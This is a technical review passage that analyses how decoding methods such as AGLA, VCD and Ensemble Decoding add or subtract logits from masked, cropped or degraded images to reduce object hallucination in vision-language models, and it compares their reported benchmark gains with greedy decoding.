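| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 |

### When the masked view can change the answer

The filter keeps both answers only if, on the original image, the less probable one has at least β times the probability of the other. With β at 0.5, the original probability of Yes must be between 1/3 and 2/3, and the margin between −0.69 and 0.69. Outside this range, only one answer remains, and AGLA gives the same output as greedy decoding on the original image alone.

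A smaller β widens this range, which is 10 to 1 for a β of 0.1 and 100 to 1 for a β of 0.01. Even a β of 0.1 can remove an unlikely answer. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 gives the wrong answer, Yes, a probability of 8.8%, just below the cutoff. With β at 1, both answers remain only if they are exactly tied, so the output is always the same as with greedy decoding.

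When the original image favors one answer by no more than 2 to 1, the masked image strongly influences the result. Even if the original image favors No by the full 2 to 1, a 59% probability for Yes on the masked image is enough to make Yes the more likely answer. Beyond that ratio, AGLA ignores the masked image.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured LLaVA-1.5's margins on the MSCOCO part of POPE. When the model answered Yes, the median margin was 3.16, or a probability of 96%. More than half of those answers therefore have margins far too large for the masked view to change them. Only about 7% of the Yes answers were hallucinations, though, so the median is a poor guide to the model's confidence when it hallucinates. Wrong answers may well have smaller margins. But if the model gives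 Yes a probability of 70% for a car that isn't there, AGLA will always answer Yes, however well the mask hides the road.

### AGLA as a change of temperature

An and colleagues describe the sum as an adaptive temperature. They write that adding the logits works like a lower temperature when the two images lead to similar predictions, steering sampling away from improbable tokens. When the predictions differ, it works like a higher temperature and brings the distribution closer to uniform, which gives correct tokens a better chance.

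When the model's predictions on the two images are similar, adding the scores strengthens the preferred answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model gave a wrong "Yes" a probability of 0.60 on both images, the sum would raise it to 0.77. On POPE, the benefit outweighs the harm because the model prefers the correct answer on most questions.

Their claim about differing predictions is true only when the disagreement is mild. Let r be the masked image's margin divided by the original's. With α at 2, the sum's margin is 1 + 2r times the original. The distribution becomes flatter only when r is between −1 and 0, that is, when the two images lead to opposite answers and the masked image's margin is smaller. In the table, a masked probability of 0.55 brings Yes to 0.50, the flattest possible distribution. At 0.60, Yes becomes more probable than No by the same margin that No had originally.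 At 0.80, AGLA gives Yes 0.91, a much more lopsided distribution than the original. Changing the temperature could not produce either reversal, because it never changes which token is the most probable.

The filter also prevents most of the flattening. If the probability of Yes is 0.30 on the original image and 0.60 on the masked one, the sum alone would be almost uniform, but the filter removes Yes, so AGLA answers No with certainty. Where flattening does happen, it can lower the probability of a correct answer as easily as that of a wrong one. AGLA is better described as greedy decoding on questions where the original image gives one answer a clear lead, and as a vote weighted towards the masked image on the rest.

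### How α and β affect accuracy

An and colleagues varied α and β with LLaVA-1.5 on the MSCOCO part of POPE in the adversarial setting, where ordinary sampling is 78.96% accurate. All their results for an α of 3 match those for a β of 0.1, so the researchers apparently kept β at 0.1 while varying α, and α at 3 while varying β, as the table assumes. The table's last column is calculated from their accuracy and recall.

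| α | β | Accuracy | Yes when object present | Yes when object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 81.80% | 75.60% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 82.83% | 76.27% | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 83.40% | 76.60% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 83.80% | 77.00% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 84.11% | 78.37% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 84.73% | 78.87% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 83.90% | 76.93% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 84.00% | 77.13% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 83.53% | 76.27% | 9.2% |

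Accuracy rises steadily with α, from 81.80% to 84.11%. An and colleagues attribute this to the local features in the masked image, but also note that a larger α acts like a lower temperature. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because even if both images gave identical logits, raising α from 0.5 to 3 would lower the effective temperature from 0.67 to 0.25. Dividing the summed logits by 1 + α would have removed the temperature effect and left only the change in weighting.

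Another of their results comes close to such a control. If the two images gave identical logits, AGLA with α at 1 would be equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They tested that temperature on the original image alone and got an accuracy of 81.77%, compared with 82.83% for AGLA with α at 1. The filter can explain little of the difference, because any answer it would remove has at most a 1% chance of being sampled at that temperature. So the masked view seems to add about one percentage point here, while the lower temperature adds 2.8 points over ordinary sampling.

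The results for β are more informative about the mask. With β at 1, AGLA should reduce to greedy decoding, and its accuracy of 83.53% is very close to the 83.63% that An and colleagues report for greedy decoding in the same setting. Lowering β to 0.01, which loosens the filter, raises accuracy to 84.73%, a gain of 36 questions in 3,000. If the masked view were useless, loosening the filter could only lower accuracy, by letting sampling pick more wrong answers. The differences among the values in between are small, and a β of 0.5 does slightly better than 0.2.

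But in this experiment the gain came from the masked view helping LLaVA-1.5 find objects it had missed, not from fewer hallucinations. Lowering β from 1 to 0.01 added about 39 correct Yes answers about objects that were present and about three wrong ones about objects that were absent. That is consistent with a model that overlooks local details, but would be unexpected if the main benefit came from hiding misleading cues such as the road. A general push towards Yes could also explain part of the gain, because the model answers Yes too rarely on this test. Half of the objects are present, and its yes-rate rose from 42.7% to 44.1%.

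Both sets of results suggest that the usual β of 0.5 is not the best choice for these questions. An and colleagues say that AGLA is robust to β on POPE and that the filter matters more for captions, where local features from the masked image could dominate without it. They give no comparable figures for captions.

### Why captions are harder

AGLA uses the same α and β for captions, where the model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step. The most likely token can then lead every alternative and still have a low probability. Suppose the caption so far ends with "In the background there is a", and the original image gives "car" a probability of 0.30 and no other word more than 0.14. Only "car" passes the cutoff of 0.15, so AGLA always picks it, even if the masked image gives it almost no probability, whereas ordinary sampling would pick it 30% of the time.

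Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, write that with the filter, the second set of logits matters only when the model is not confident. That is accurate for yes/no questions, but in captions, whether the second set matters depends on the top token's lead over the runner-up. *Self-Aug* (2025) criticizes the filter on similar grounds, calling it "confidence-agnostic" because its cutoff depends only on the top token, and proposes a threshold that adapts to the shape of the distribution.

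Another difficulty is that the model receives the caption's earlier words as input with both images. Once AGLA has written "car", it can no longer use the masked image as an independent check on whether the picture contains a car. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute the higher hallucination rate of long answers partly to the models' reliance on the text already written.

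Words that name no object can still affect which objects the model mentions later. Chen, Li and colleagues took 120 images for which LLaVA-1.5 had written a first sentence without hallucinated objects. They extended each sentence with either neutral filler or a passage about bright, vivid colors, neither of which mentioned a new object, and let the model continue. The continuation contained a hallucinated object in 20.00% of cases after the neutral filler and 31.67% after the colorful passage. Hallucinated objects made up nearly the same share of all objects mentioned (23.70% and 24.10%), so the model probably named more objects in total after the colorful passage. AGLA can therefore raise or lower the CHAIR score by changing an adjective early in a caption, without correcting any decision about an object.

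Small differences also grow over a long answer, so the equivalence with greedy decoding is much weaker for captions. Bendre and colleagues applied the filter alone to ordinary sampling on 60 open-ended questions and measured how much the vocabulary of the answers overlapped with that of greedy answers, where 1 means that the two answers use exactly the same tokens. With β at 1, the overlap was 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.73 for InternVL3. They attribute the shortfall to near-ties between the top two tokens, since one different choice early on changes everything after it. With β at 0.6, LLaVA-1.5's overlap fell to 0.51, even though on a yes/no question the same filter would let sampling depart from greedy decoding only when the odds between yes and no were closer than 1.7 to 1.

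Adding logits also works less well over many steps for a mathematical reason. Ideally, the sum would favor captions that are probable as a whole given either image. But AGLA combines the probabilities one token at a time and rescales them after each step, which can favor openings that suit both images but don't lead to a probable caption.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a small text-only model, to demonstrate the problem. It combines the model's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much weight to endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". For example, suppose each prompt gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "Carl" 0.1. The product then favors "a" by 25 to 1. But if "great guy" follows "a"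 only 5% of the time, while "Sagan" nearly always follows "Carl", the product for the whole phrase favors "Carl Sagan" by about 16 to 1.

As a check, they scored the same endings under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the products of whole-phrase probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token version. The two prompts whose scores were combined are about different things, whereas AGLA's two images show the same scene, so the distortion in AGLA's captions is probably smaller. The distortion should be largest when the mask hides much of the scene, because the two images then support quite different captions after the same opening words.

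## Whether to add or subtract the masked image's scores

AGLA adds the masked image's scores because An and colleagues designed its mask to keep the part of the image that bears on the question. If a mask removed that part instead, subtracting the scores would make more sense, as contrastive decoding does. AGLA is therefore an ensemble of two views and not contrastive decoding in the strict sense, although papers often group the two together. For example, *Breaking the Illusion* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) lists AGLA among methods that weaken the visual evidence and then mark down tokens whose scores stay the same. AGLA does nearly the opposite by favoring tokens that still score well on the masked image.

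### How each rule changes the margin

In VCD, Leng and colleagues add the noise in many small steps, until much of the image's content is gone. The model then has to rely more on what it would expect to find in such a scene. VCD scores each token y as

s(y) = (1 + α) · z_orig(y) − α · z_deg(y)

where z_deg(y) is the token's logit given the degraded image, and it applies the plausibility constraint as well. The formula can be rewritten as z_orig(y) + α · (z_orig(y) − z_deg(y)), which shows that VCD rewards tokens that depend on seeing the image clearly.

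To compare this with addition, take one true answer and one false answer, and let M be the logit of the true one minus the logit of the false one. Applying each rule to both answers and taking the difference gives

Addition: M_orig + α · M_masked

Subtraction: M_orig + α · (M_orig − M_deg)

Adding the masked image's scores helps when the model, given that image, scores the true answer above the false one. Subtraction helps if degrading the image lowers the true answer's score relative to the false answer's.

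With α at 2, addition corrects a wrong answer only if the masked view favors the right answer by more than half the margin by which the original image favored the wrong one. With α at 1, subtraction corrects it only if the degraded image favors the wrong answer by more than twice that original margin. The table applies both rules to the same second view with these values of α. The original margins are all small enough for both answers to pass the filter.

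| Original margin | Second view's margin | After addition | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| +0.4 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.2 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The first two rows could describe the empty street, where the model wrongly reports a car. In the first row, the mask hides the road, No scores higher than Yes on the masked image, and adding those scores corrects the answer. In the second, noise leaves only the blurred outline of a street, so Yes leads No by even more than on the full image, and subtracting the noisy image's scores corrects the answer.

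In the next two rows, each rule turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a bicycle is half hidden behind a bin, and the model correctly but hesitantly answers Yes. If AGLA's mask covers the bicycle, the model favors No on the masked image, and addition gives the wrong answer. Subtraction fails if the blurred street leads the model to guess Yes more confidently than it did from the clear photograph. Subtraction penalizes that guess, though it is right, because the model didn't need to see the bicycle to make it.

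The last two rows show that each rule can sharpen the distribution without changing the top answer. Addition does this when the second view is nearly identical to the original, and subtraction does it when the model scores all answers equally on the second view. In both cases, the output under greedy decoding would stay the same.

Adding the masked image's scores requires a mask that keeps the bicycle and hides the road that suggests a car, while subtracting them requires the reverse. A saliency map that wrongly marks the road as evidence of a car would undermine both methods. The road would stay in the image whose scores are added, and it would be missing from the image whose scores are subtracted, which is meant to reveal the road's influence.

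VCD's results show that noise can shift a model's answers toward either Yes or No. On adversarial questions about GQA images, Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.08% to 76.09%. Recall rose from 79.16% to 88.75%, but precision fell from 73.19% to 70.83%. These figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered Yes for 36.6% of absent objects, up from 29.0%. For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives a fall from 43.2% to 35.8%. One explanation is that noise makes LLaVA-1.5 less inclined to answer Yes whatever the image shows, so subtracting the noisy image's scores favours Yes. Noise may make InstructBLIP more inclined to answer Yes, in which case subtraction favours No.

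### Removing the evidence before subtracting

Noise degrades the whole image, including any misleading cues that the degraded view should keep. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu instead try to remove only the main objects. They average the attention from DINO's summary token to each patch over the last layer's heads, then enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image. They replace the most salient 80% of pixels with the image's mean color and apply VCD's formula.

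With the stated setting, their mask formula as printed would replace the least salient pixels, which is evidently a slip. They point out that reversing the sign would highlight the evidence, as AGLA does. Adding the scores for the reversed mask would have directly tested addition against subtraction with the same saliency map, but they report no such experiment.

Their results for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, averaged over the three image collections, use RePOPE's corrected labels for the MSCOCO images:

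| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | Precision, adversarial | Recall, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.7% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| VCD | 87.6% | 83.0% | 79.4% | 76.6% | 83.7% |
| AGLA | 88.0% | 85.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Mask What Matters | 89.5% | 85.7% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 84.7% |

Mask What Matters, the subtractive method, has the highest accuracy in all three settings, but AGLA has the highest precision. AGLA's recall is also lower, so it must have given fewer false Yes answers. Mask What Matters is more accurate because it finds more of the objects that are present, though it also answers Yes for slightly more that are absent. If the aim is strictly to reduce hallucination, AGLA does better on these results.

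On MME's four hallucination categories, LLaVA-1.5's scores add up to 507 with sampling, 549 with VCD, 584 with AGLA and 630 with Mask What Matters. But each category has only 60 questions, and sampling's score on position alone had a standard deviation of 41 points over three runs. Chen, Liu and Qiu used default settings for the other methods but don't state α or β for their own, so it is hard to tell how much their version of the filter contributed.

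The fill color made little difference. On the MSCOCO images, F1 was 90.7% (random setting), 88.6% (popular) and 86.4% (adversarial) with black, and 90.5%, 88.6% and 86.2% with the mean color. Blurring the salient region instead did slightly worse, at 89.4%, 88.1% and 86.0%. This is consistent with the margin rule, because blur leaves large shapes and colors visible.

More surprisingly, the size of the mask hardly mattered. Removing 20% of the image gave almost the same F1 as removing 80%, with a spread of at most 0.6 points in any setting. The two masks leave very different amounts of evidence, particularly when the question is about a small object in the background. Perhaps the most salient fifth of the image usually contains the evidence needed to answer the question, or perhaps much of the gain doesn't depend on what the mask removes. A random mask of the same size would help decide between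 these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

Chen, Liu and Qiu list as a limitation that their mask ignores the question and may therefore suppress regions relevant to it. But a mask for a subtractive method should normally suppress those regions. The risk is instead that they stay visible, because M_deg is then close to M_orig and subtraction has almost no effect.

*Contrastive Region Guidance* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2024) removes the evidence more precisely by locating the relevant objects first. It blacks out the boxes around them and subtracts the masked image's scores with α set to 1. If the user supplies no boxes, the method extracts the noun phrases from the text and passes them to GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a description. In one example, a bowl is to the right of a chair, but the model's answer is "under". "Under" still scores higher than "right"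 when both objects are blacked out, so subtraction lowers its score enough for "right" to rank first.

Several masks were tested with LLaVA-1.6-34B on What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs of pairs of household objects in different positions. The hardest measure requires the model to match all four photographs in a set with the right prepositions.

| Second image | Single photographs | Pairs | Sets of four |
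|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| One object blacked out | 86.7% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Combined mask over both objects | 85.8% | 78.6% | 60.1% |
| Objects blacked out along their outlines | 85.4% | 75.4% | 55.7% |
| Whole image blacked out | 82.6% | 75.2% | 53.8% |
| Separate box for each object | 87.6% | 80.3% | 64.0% |

The choice of region matters here. Blacking out the whole image leaves the model with little but its language prior, and subtracting that prior didn't help. Masks that followed objects' outlines did worse than boxes, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the model still recognizing objects by their shape. On single photographs, the easiest measure, only separate boxes beat the original, and most of the masks lowered the score.

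These gains are not due to a lower chance of sampling a bad token, because the researchers scored fixed answers on What'sUp and used greedy decoding wherever the model had to write text. GroundingDINO adds information about where the objects are, but drawing its boxes on the image without any subtraction lowered the score on sets of four to 39.7%, so showing the model the boxes was not enough for it to use that information.

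The same method had mixed effects on ViP-Bench, which has 303 questions about marked regions. It raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's average from 45.0 to 56.1, but LLaVA-1.5-13B's only from 40.2 to 41.8. The 13B model's scores for knowledge, object relations and language generation fell, the last from 40.5 to 32.6. A likely reason is that written answers need many words that don't depend on the marked region, and subtraction can penalize those words when the masked image supports them as well or better.

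Contrastive Region Guidance is limited in reducing object hallucination because an absent object, such as a car, has no box to black out. If the detector finds nothing, the two images are identical and subtraction leaves the margin unchanged.

### When it is unclear which view has the evidence

Detectors sometimes return a box for an absent object. In *HALC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a detector could often return a box for a hallucinated word, especially with a low confidence threshold. In their example, a man on a beach holds a clock, and the model calls it a surfboard. The detector's box for "surfboard" contains the clock, so that region is useful to re-examine.

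HALC checks words while the model writes. If the latest word could name an object, an attribute or a relation, the method does the following:

1. It asks a detector for the region that matches the word.
2. It crops several views centered on that region, each larger than the last by a constant factor.
3. It runs the model on every view and selects the pairs of views whose output distributions differ most.
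4. It subtracts each pair in both directions, with (1 + α) times one view's logits minus α times the other's.
5. It adds each resulting word to the text so far and keeps the candidates that best match the original image, according to a separate matching score.

HALC subtracts in both directions because nobody knows in advance which view is better. A tight crop can cut off context that the model needs, and a wide one can include the beach again. In the example, the probability of "clock" peaked sharply at one intermediate size, while that of "surfboard" changed gradually. Trying both directions avoids fixing the sign in advance, but the choice then depends on the matching score, which can also be biased.

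To motivate their method, Chen, Zhao and colleagues searched by brute force for the best view for each word and found that using that view eliminated more than 84.5% of the hallucinations on three categories of MME. This is a generous upper limit, because the search used the correct answers to choose the view. On yes/no questions, even if five views each gave a random answer, at least one would be right 97% of the time.

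### Adding enlarged parts of the image

Crops can also be added. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR, split the image into four overlapping parts and combine the model's scores for each part with those for the whole. Their method, Ensemble Decoding, computes

s(y) = (1 − α) · z_orig(y) + α · Σ_k f_k · z_k(y)

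where z_k(y) is the logit for part k. The weights f_k add up to one and depend on how much attention the model pays to each part of the original image. The method recalculates them for every new token, whereas AGLA keeps the same mask throughout a caption.

This method has two advantages over AGLA's formula. The vision encoder processes each part at its full input resolution, so a small object takes up more image tokens. The method's weights also sum to one, so identical views would leave the distribution unchanged rather than sharpen it.

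Addition fails here if the parts without the object outweigh the part that contains it. Suppose one quarter of the image shows a bicycle and has a margin of +2 for Yes, while the other three quarters each have a margin of −1. Their plain average is −0.25. If the original margin is +0.2 and α is 0.5, the combined margin is −0.025, so the answer wrongly changes to No. If attention gives the bicycle's quarter a weight of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05, the combined margin is about +0.88. In the actual experiment, replacing the attention weights with equal ones lowered accuracy on adversarial MSCOCO questions from 84.97% to 81.23%. Removing the overlap between parts lowered it to 81.40%, probably because the cuts went through objects.

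Cho and colleagues compare their method with AGLA on all three image collections. Their method was more accurate in the random setting (90.08% against 88.54%) and the popular setting (86.09% against 85.14%). For the adversarial setting they report 82.75% against 81.13%, but their results for the separate collections imply that the first figure should be about 81.9%, and they seem to have swapped accuracy and F1 in that row. As in the comparison with Mask What Matters, AGLA had higher precision and lower recall in every setting. So both a method that adds the masked image's scores and one that subtracts them beat AGLA by finding more of the objects that are present.

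The improvement depends heavily on the filter. Without it, adding the logits with the default α of 0.5 raised accuracy in the random setting on MSCOCO only from 81.40% with the original image to 82.22%. With the filter, accuracy was 89.63%. Some of this larger gain may still come from the enlarged parts, because Ensemble Decoding filters tokens by their probabilities given the parts, which worked better than filtering by the original image.

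On 100 captions, Ensemble Decoding and AGLA had the same sentence-level CHAIR score, 43.0%, but Ensemble Decoding mentioned more of the objects in the images, with a recall of 82.5% against 78.9%. Ensemble Decoding took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 1.4 times for AGLA. A faster version of Ensemble Decoding that uses only the part of the image with the most attention was slightly quicker than AGLA, but its recall fell to 74.0%. Ensemble Decoding also had trouble with counting, probably because splitting the image can cut objects apart or duplicate them.

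### Choosing the sign from the outputs

Some methods build the second view from the model's own attention, which makes it harder to know whether to add or subtract the scores. The attended patches' scores should be added if the model attends to the bicycle, which is evidence, but subtracted if it attends to the road, which is a misleading cue. Earlier subtractive methods differed on which patches cause hallucination. AvisC attributes it to heavily attended patches, and SID to lightly attended ones.

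*Mixture of Decoding* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds or subtracts the masked input's logits depending on how closely the model's outputs on the full and masked inputs agree. The method masks the input by keeping the 20% of image tokens that receive the most attention and setting the rest to zero. It then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, which is zero when they are identical. If the divergence is at most 0.05, it adds the masked input's logits with a weight of 4; otherwise, it subtracts them with α set to 1. The reasoning is that agreement means the model has attended to the right place.

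The margin formulas show that this rule can behave oddly on yes/no questions:

| Yes, original | Yes, attended tokens only | Operation | Yes, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Add | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | Subtract | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Subtract | 0.20 |

In the first row, the two views disagree slightly, and the second view changes the answer. In the second row, they disagree strongly, yet the original answer becomes much more certain. If that answer was wrong and the attended tokens supported the right one, subtraction makes the error worse. In the third row, Yes scores higher in both views, but the result is No. This is the intended correction if the model attended to the road and hallucinated a car, but if it attended to a bicycle that was actually there, the method has removed a correct answer because the evidence for it was too clear.

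Chen, Zhang and colleagues support their criterion by showing that hallucinated answers on POPE more often have higher divergences than correct ones. In captions, divergence correlated at 0.85 with the object-level CHAIR score. This makes divergence a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the attention was wrong. An uncertain model might make more mistakes, and might also change its answer more when it loses 80% of the image tokens.

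Their ablation is especially informative because it adds and subtracts the same view. The scores are totals for the four MME categories:

| Model | Sampling | Always add | Always subtract | Mixture of Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 510.0 | 615.0 | 620.0 | 638.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 581.7 | 603.3 | 603.3 | 613.3 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 595.0 | 638.3 | 633.3 | 653.3 |

Adding scores and subtracting them gave almost the same improvement over sampling for all three models. The two operations might have helped on different questions, in which case choosing between them would be worthwhile. But most of the improvement might instead come from something they share, such as a sharper distribution or a filter, and have little to do with whether scores are added or subtracted.

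The gain from mixing addition and subtraction is small. One more correct answer adds between 1.7 and 5 points to an MME score, so the 18.3 points between always subtracting and mixing for LLaVA-1.5 could come from as few as four questions. The researchers also used a single random seed. On POPE's adversarial questions about MSCOCO images, Mixture of Decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 79.7%, compared with 76.3% for VCD. In captions, it lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score from 52.8% to 42.6% while recall rose slightly, so the improvement didn't come from naming fewer real objects.

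### Adding one view and subtracting another

Another option is to build a separate view for each sign. Positive-and-Negative Decoding, from Jiang and colleagues, computes

s(y) = z_orig(y) + α · z_pos(y) − γ · z_neg(y)

Both views use attention maps from BLIP-ITM, AGLA's matching model. For the positive view, the method averages the maps over several layers and amplifies the image representation where the average is high, without blacking anything out. For the negative view, it takes the lowest value across the layers at each position. It then replaces the regions where this value is high, which are those salient in every layer, with noise.

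The margin becomes M_orig + α · M_pos − γ · M_neg. When α and γ are equal, this simplifies to M_orig + α · (M_pos − M_neg), so any bias the two altered views share, such as an equal lean towards Yes, cancels out and adds nothing to M_orig. However, the method needs three runs of the model per token, while AGLA needs two.

| Views used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 78.53% | 77.04% |
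| Original and positive | 83.14% | 82.21% |
| Original and negative | 82.23% | 80.67% |
| Positive and negative | 83.60% | 82.35% |
| All three | 84.03% | 83.48% |

On adversarial POPE questions, the positive view alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.61 points, the other view alone by 3.70, and both together by 5.50. Jiang and colleagues call the two views "strongly synergistic", but their gains overlap heavily, since adding the second view to the positive one brought only 0.89 points more. The positive view alone was also no better than AGLA, which had an accuracy of 83.13% in their comparison.

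Their results in the other two settings are harder to use. For LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary decoding in the random setting, they report 96.23% precision and 82.99% recall. On balanced questions, those figures would give an accuracy of about 90%, but they report 83.00%.

### Different degraded images correct different errors

Combining views would be most useful if each one corrected errors that the others missed. Lee, Tsai and Chiu examined this in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding* by subtracting the scores for four kinds of input: a noisy image, no image, an image shrunk by a factor of 32 and enlarged again, and an edited image. To make the edited image, they prompted an image-editing model to insert the object named in the question.

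The comparison used the first token of each answer and always took the most probable one, so random sampling did not affect the results. Each method corrected some wrong answers and made a smaller number of right answers wrong. For most pairs of methods, only a small share of the answers that either method corrected were corrected by both. These results are good evidence that the degraded images expose different weaknesses, and that an improvement in average accuracy can hide a fair number of new mistakes.

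| Image subtracted | InstructBLIP, adversarial | LLaVA-1.5, random | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 83.2% | 78.5% |
| Noisy | 77.9% | 86.3% | 81.0% |
| No image | 80.2% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Shrunk and enlarged | 80.1% | 87.9% | 82.4% |
| Edited | 82.9% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 82.8% | 87.2% | 83.3% |

The edited image worked best for InstructBLIP on adversarial questions and made no difference to LLaVA-1.5 on random ones. The margin rule may explain this. With the object inserted, the model nearly always answers Yes, so subtracting the edited image's scores pushes every answer towards No, whether or not the object was in the original photograph. That should help InstructBLIP, which answered Yes too often in the experiments of Leng and colleagues, but not LLaVA-1.5, which answers Yes too rarely on MSCOCO questions.

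Lee, Tsai and Chiu propose using all four images and giving more weight to those for which the model's output is most uncertain, as measured by entropy. This had the best average, but it was only 0.9 points better than shrinking the image, which needs one extra run instead of four. It was also worse than shrinking alone for LLaVA-1.5 in the random setting. The methods' corrections overlap little, so an ideal selector could do much better than any one method, but averaging the methods also includes their mistakes.

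### Sampling as the usual baseline

Most of these papers, including those on VCD, Ensemble Decoding and Mixture of Decoding, compare their methods with ordinary sampling, so part of each gain may come only from randomly picking a wrong word less often. Contrastive Region Guidance is an exception because it uses greedy decoding. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is another, because its baselines include greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable. Its method drafts an answer, pairs the objects in the draft with those found by a detector, and then adjusts the scores using stock images of single objects.

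The baseline may also be mislabeled. Jiang and colleagues describe theirs as greedy decoding, but its accuracy of 78.53% is close to what An and colleagues report for sampling on adversarial MSCOCO questions, and about five points below what they report for greedy decoding. If the baseline actually used sampling, the 5.5-point gain from Positive-and-Negative Decoding would shrink to roughly 0.4 points against greedy decoding.

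## AGLA's reported gains and how much greedy decoding explains

AGLA's main results also use ordinary sampling as the baseline. On one part of POPE, An and colleagues also compared AGLA with greedy decoding on the original image, which by itself gave almost all of AGLA's improvement over sampling.

### The gains over sampling

An and colleagues tested AGLA on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and MiniCPM-V, and report results averaged over three runs. Their reported average gain of 5.5 points in POPE accuracy covers only the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the three image collections and three settings.

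| Model | Sampling | AGLA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.83% | 84.94% | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 81.03% | 86.03% | 5.0 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 76.30% | 82.15% | 5.9 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 77.12% | 82.97% | 5.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 81.13% | 83.21% | 2.1 |
| MiniCPM-V | 79.74% | 82.03% | 2.3 |

Larger versions of the same model gained about as much as the smaller ones, but Qwen-VL and MiniCPM-V gained less than half as much. One possible reason is that sampling does less harm to a model that puts more of its probability on one answer. On MSCOCO questions about randomly chosen absent objects, Qwen-VL with sampling wrongly answered Yes only 2.3% of the time, compared with 17.8% for InstructBLIP 7B. AGLA lowered these rates to 1.3% and 5.2%. Random absent objects are the easiest to reject, so many of InstructBLIP's errors probably occurred because sampling picked the less likely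 answer.

Another team, Chen, Liu and Qiu, reproduced AGLA's gain over sampling, but found a smaller one. Using corrected labels for the MSCOCO images, they measured an average gain of 3.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.3 for Qwen-VL. They did not compare AGLA with greedy decoding.

An and colleagues report their largest gain on ROPE, a benchmark that tests several objects in an image at once, where the Adversarial-A score rose from 10.69 to 43.77. They had found that hallucination becomes more common as images contain more objects, so they would expect AGLA to help most on this kind of test.

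Sampling can reduce accuracy most when an answer names several objects, because each name takes a separate draw. Suppose a model has to name five objects and gives the correct name a probability of 80% each time. Greedy decoding would always pick the most likely name and get all five right, while sampling would do so in only 33% of runs. A large gain over sampling is therefore weak evidence that the masked image helps.

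### AGLA against greedy decoding

An and colleagues ran their comparison with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, using the adversarial setting of the MSCOCO part of POPE. Their greedy version of AGLA set α to 1 and β to 0.1 instead of the usual 2 and 0.5, so the table also includes their result for sampling with the same values.

| Method | α | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, sampling | – | – | 78.96% |
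| Original image, greedy | – | – | 83.63% |
| AGLA, sampling | 2 | 0.5 | 83.87% |
| AGLA, sampling | 1 | 0.1 | 82.83% |
| AGLA, greedy | 1 | 0.1 | 85.00% |

With its usual settings, AGLA is 4.91 points more accurate than sampling from the original image. Greedy decoding is 4.67 points more accurate than sampling, which is 95% of AGLA's gain, and it needs neither a mask nor a second run of the model. The remaining 0.24 points amount to about seven questions in 3,000.

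This comparison is slightly unfair to AGLA, which still samples its answers and so gets some questions wrong by chance. When both methods use greedy decoding, AGLA leads by 1.37 points, or 41 questions. Sharpening can't explain a lead under greedy decoding, so this one must come from the masked image's scores.

With the same α and β, AGLA's advantage is 3.87 points under sampling, and only about a third of that remains when both methods use greedy decoding. An and colleagues' experiment with a lower temperature led to a similar estimate, with about one point attributable to the masked image.

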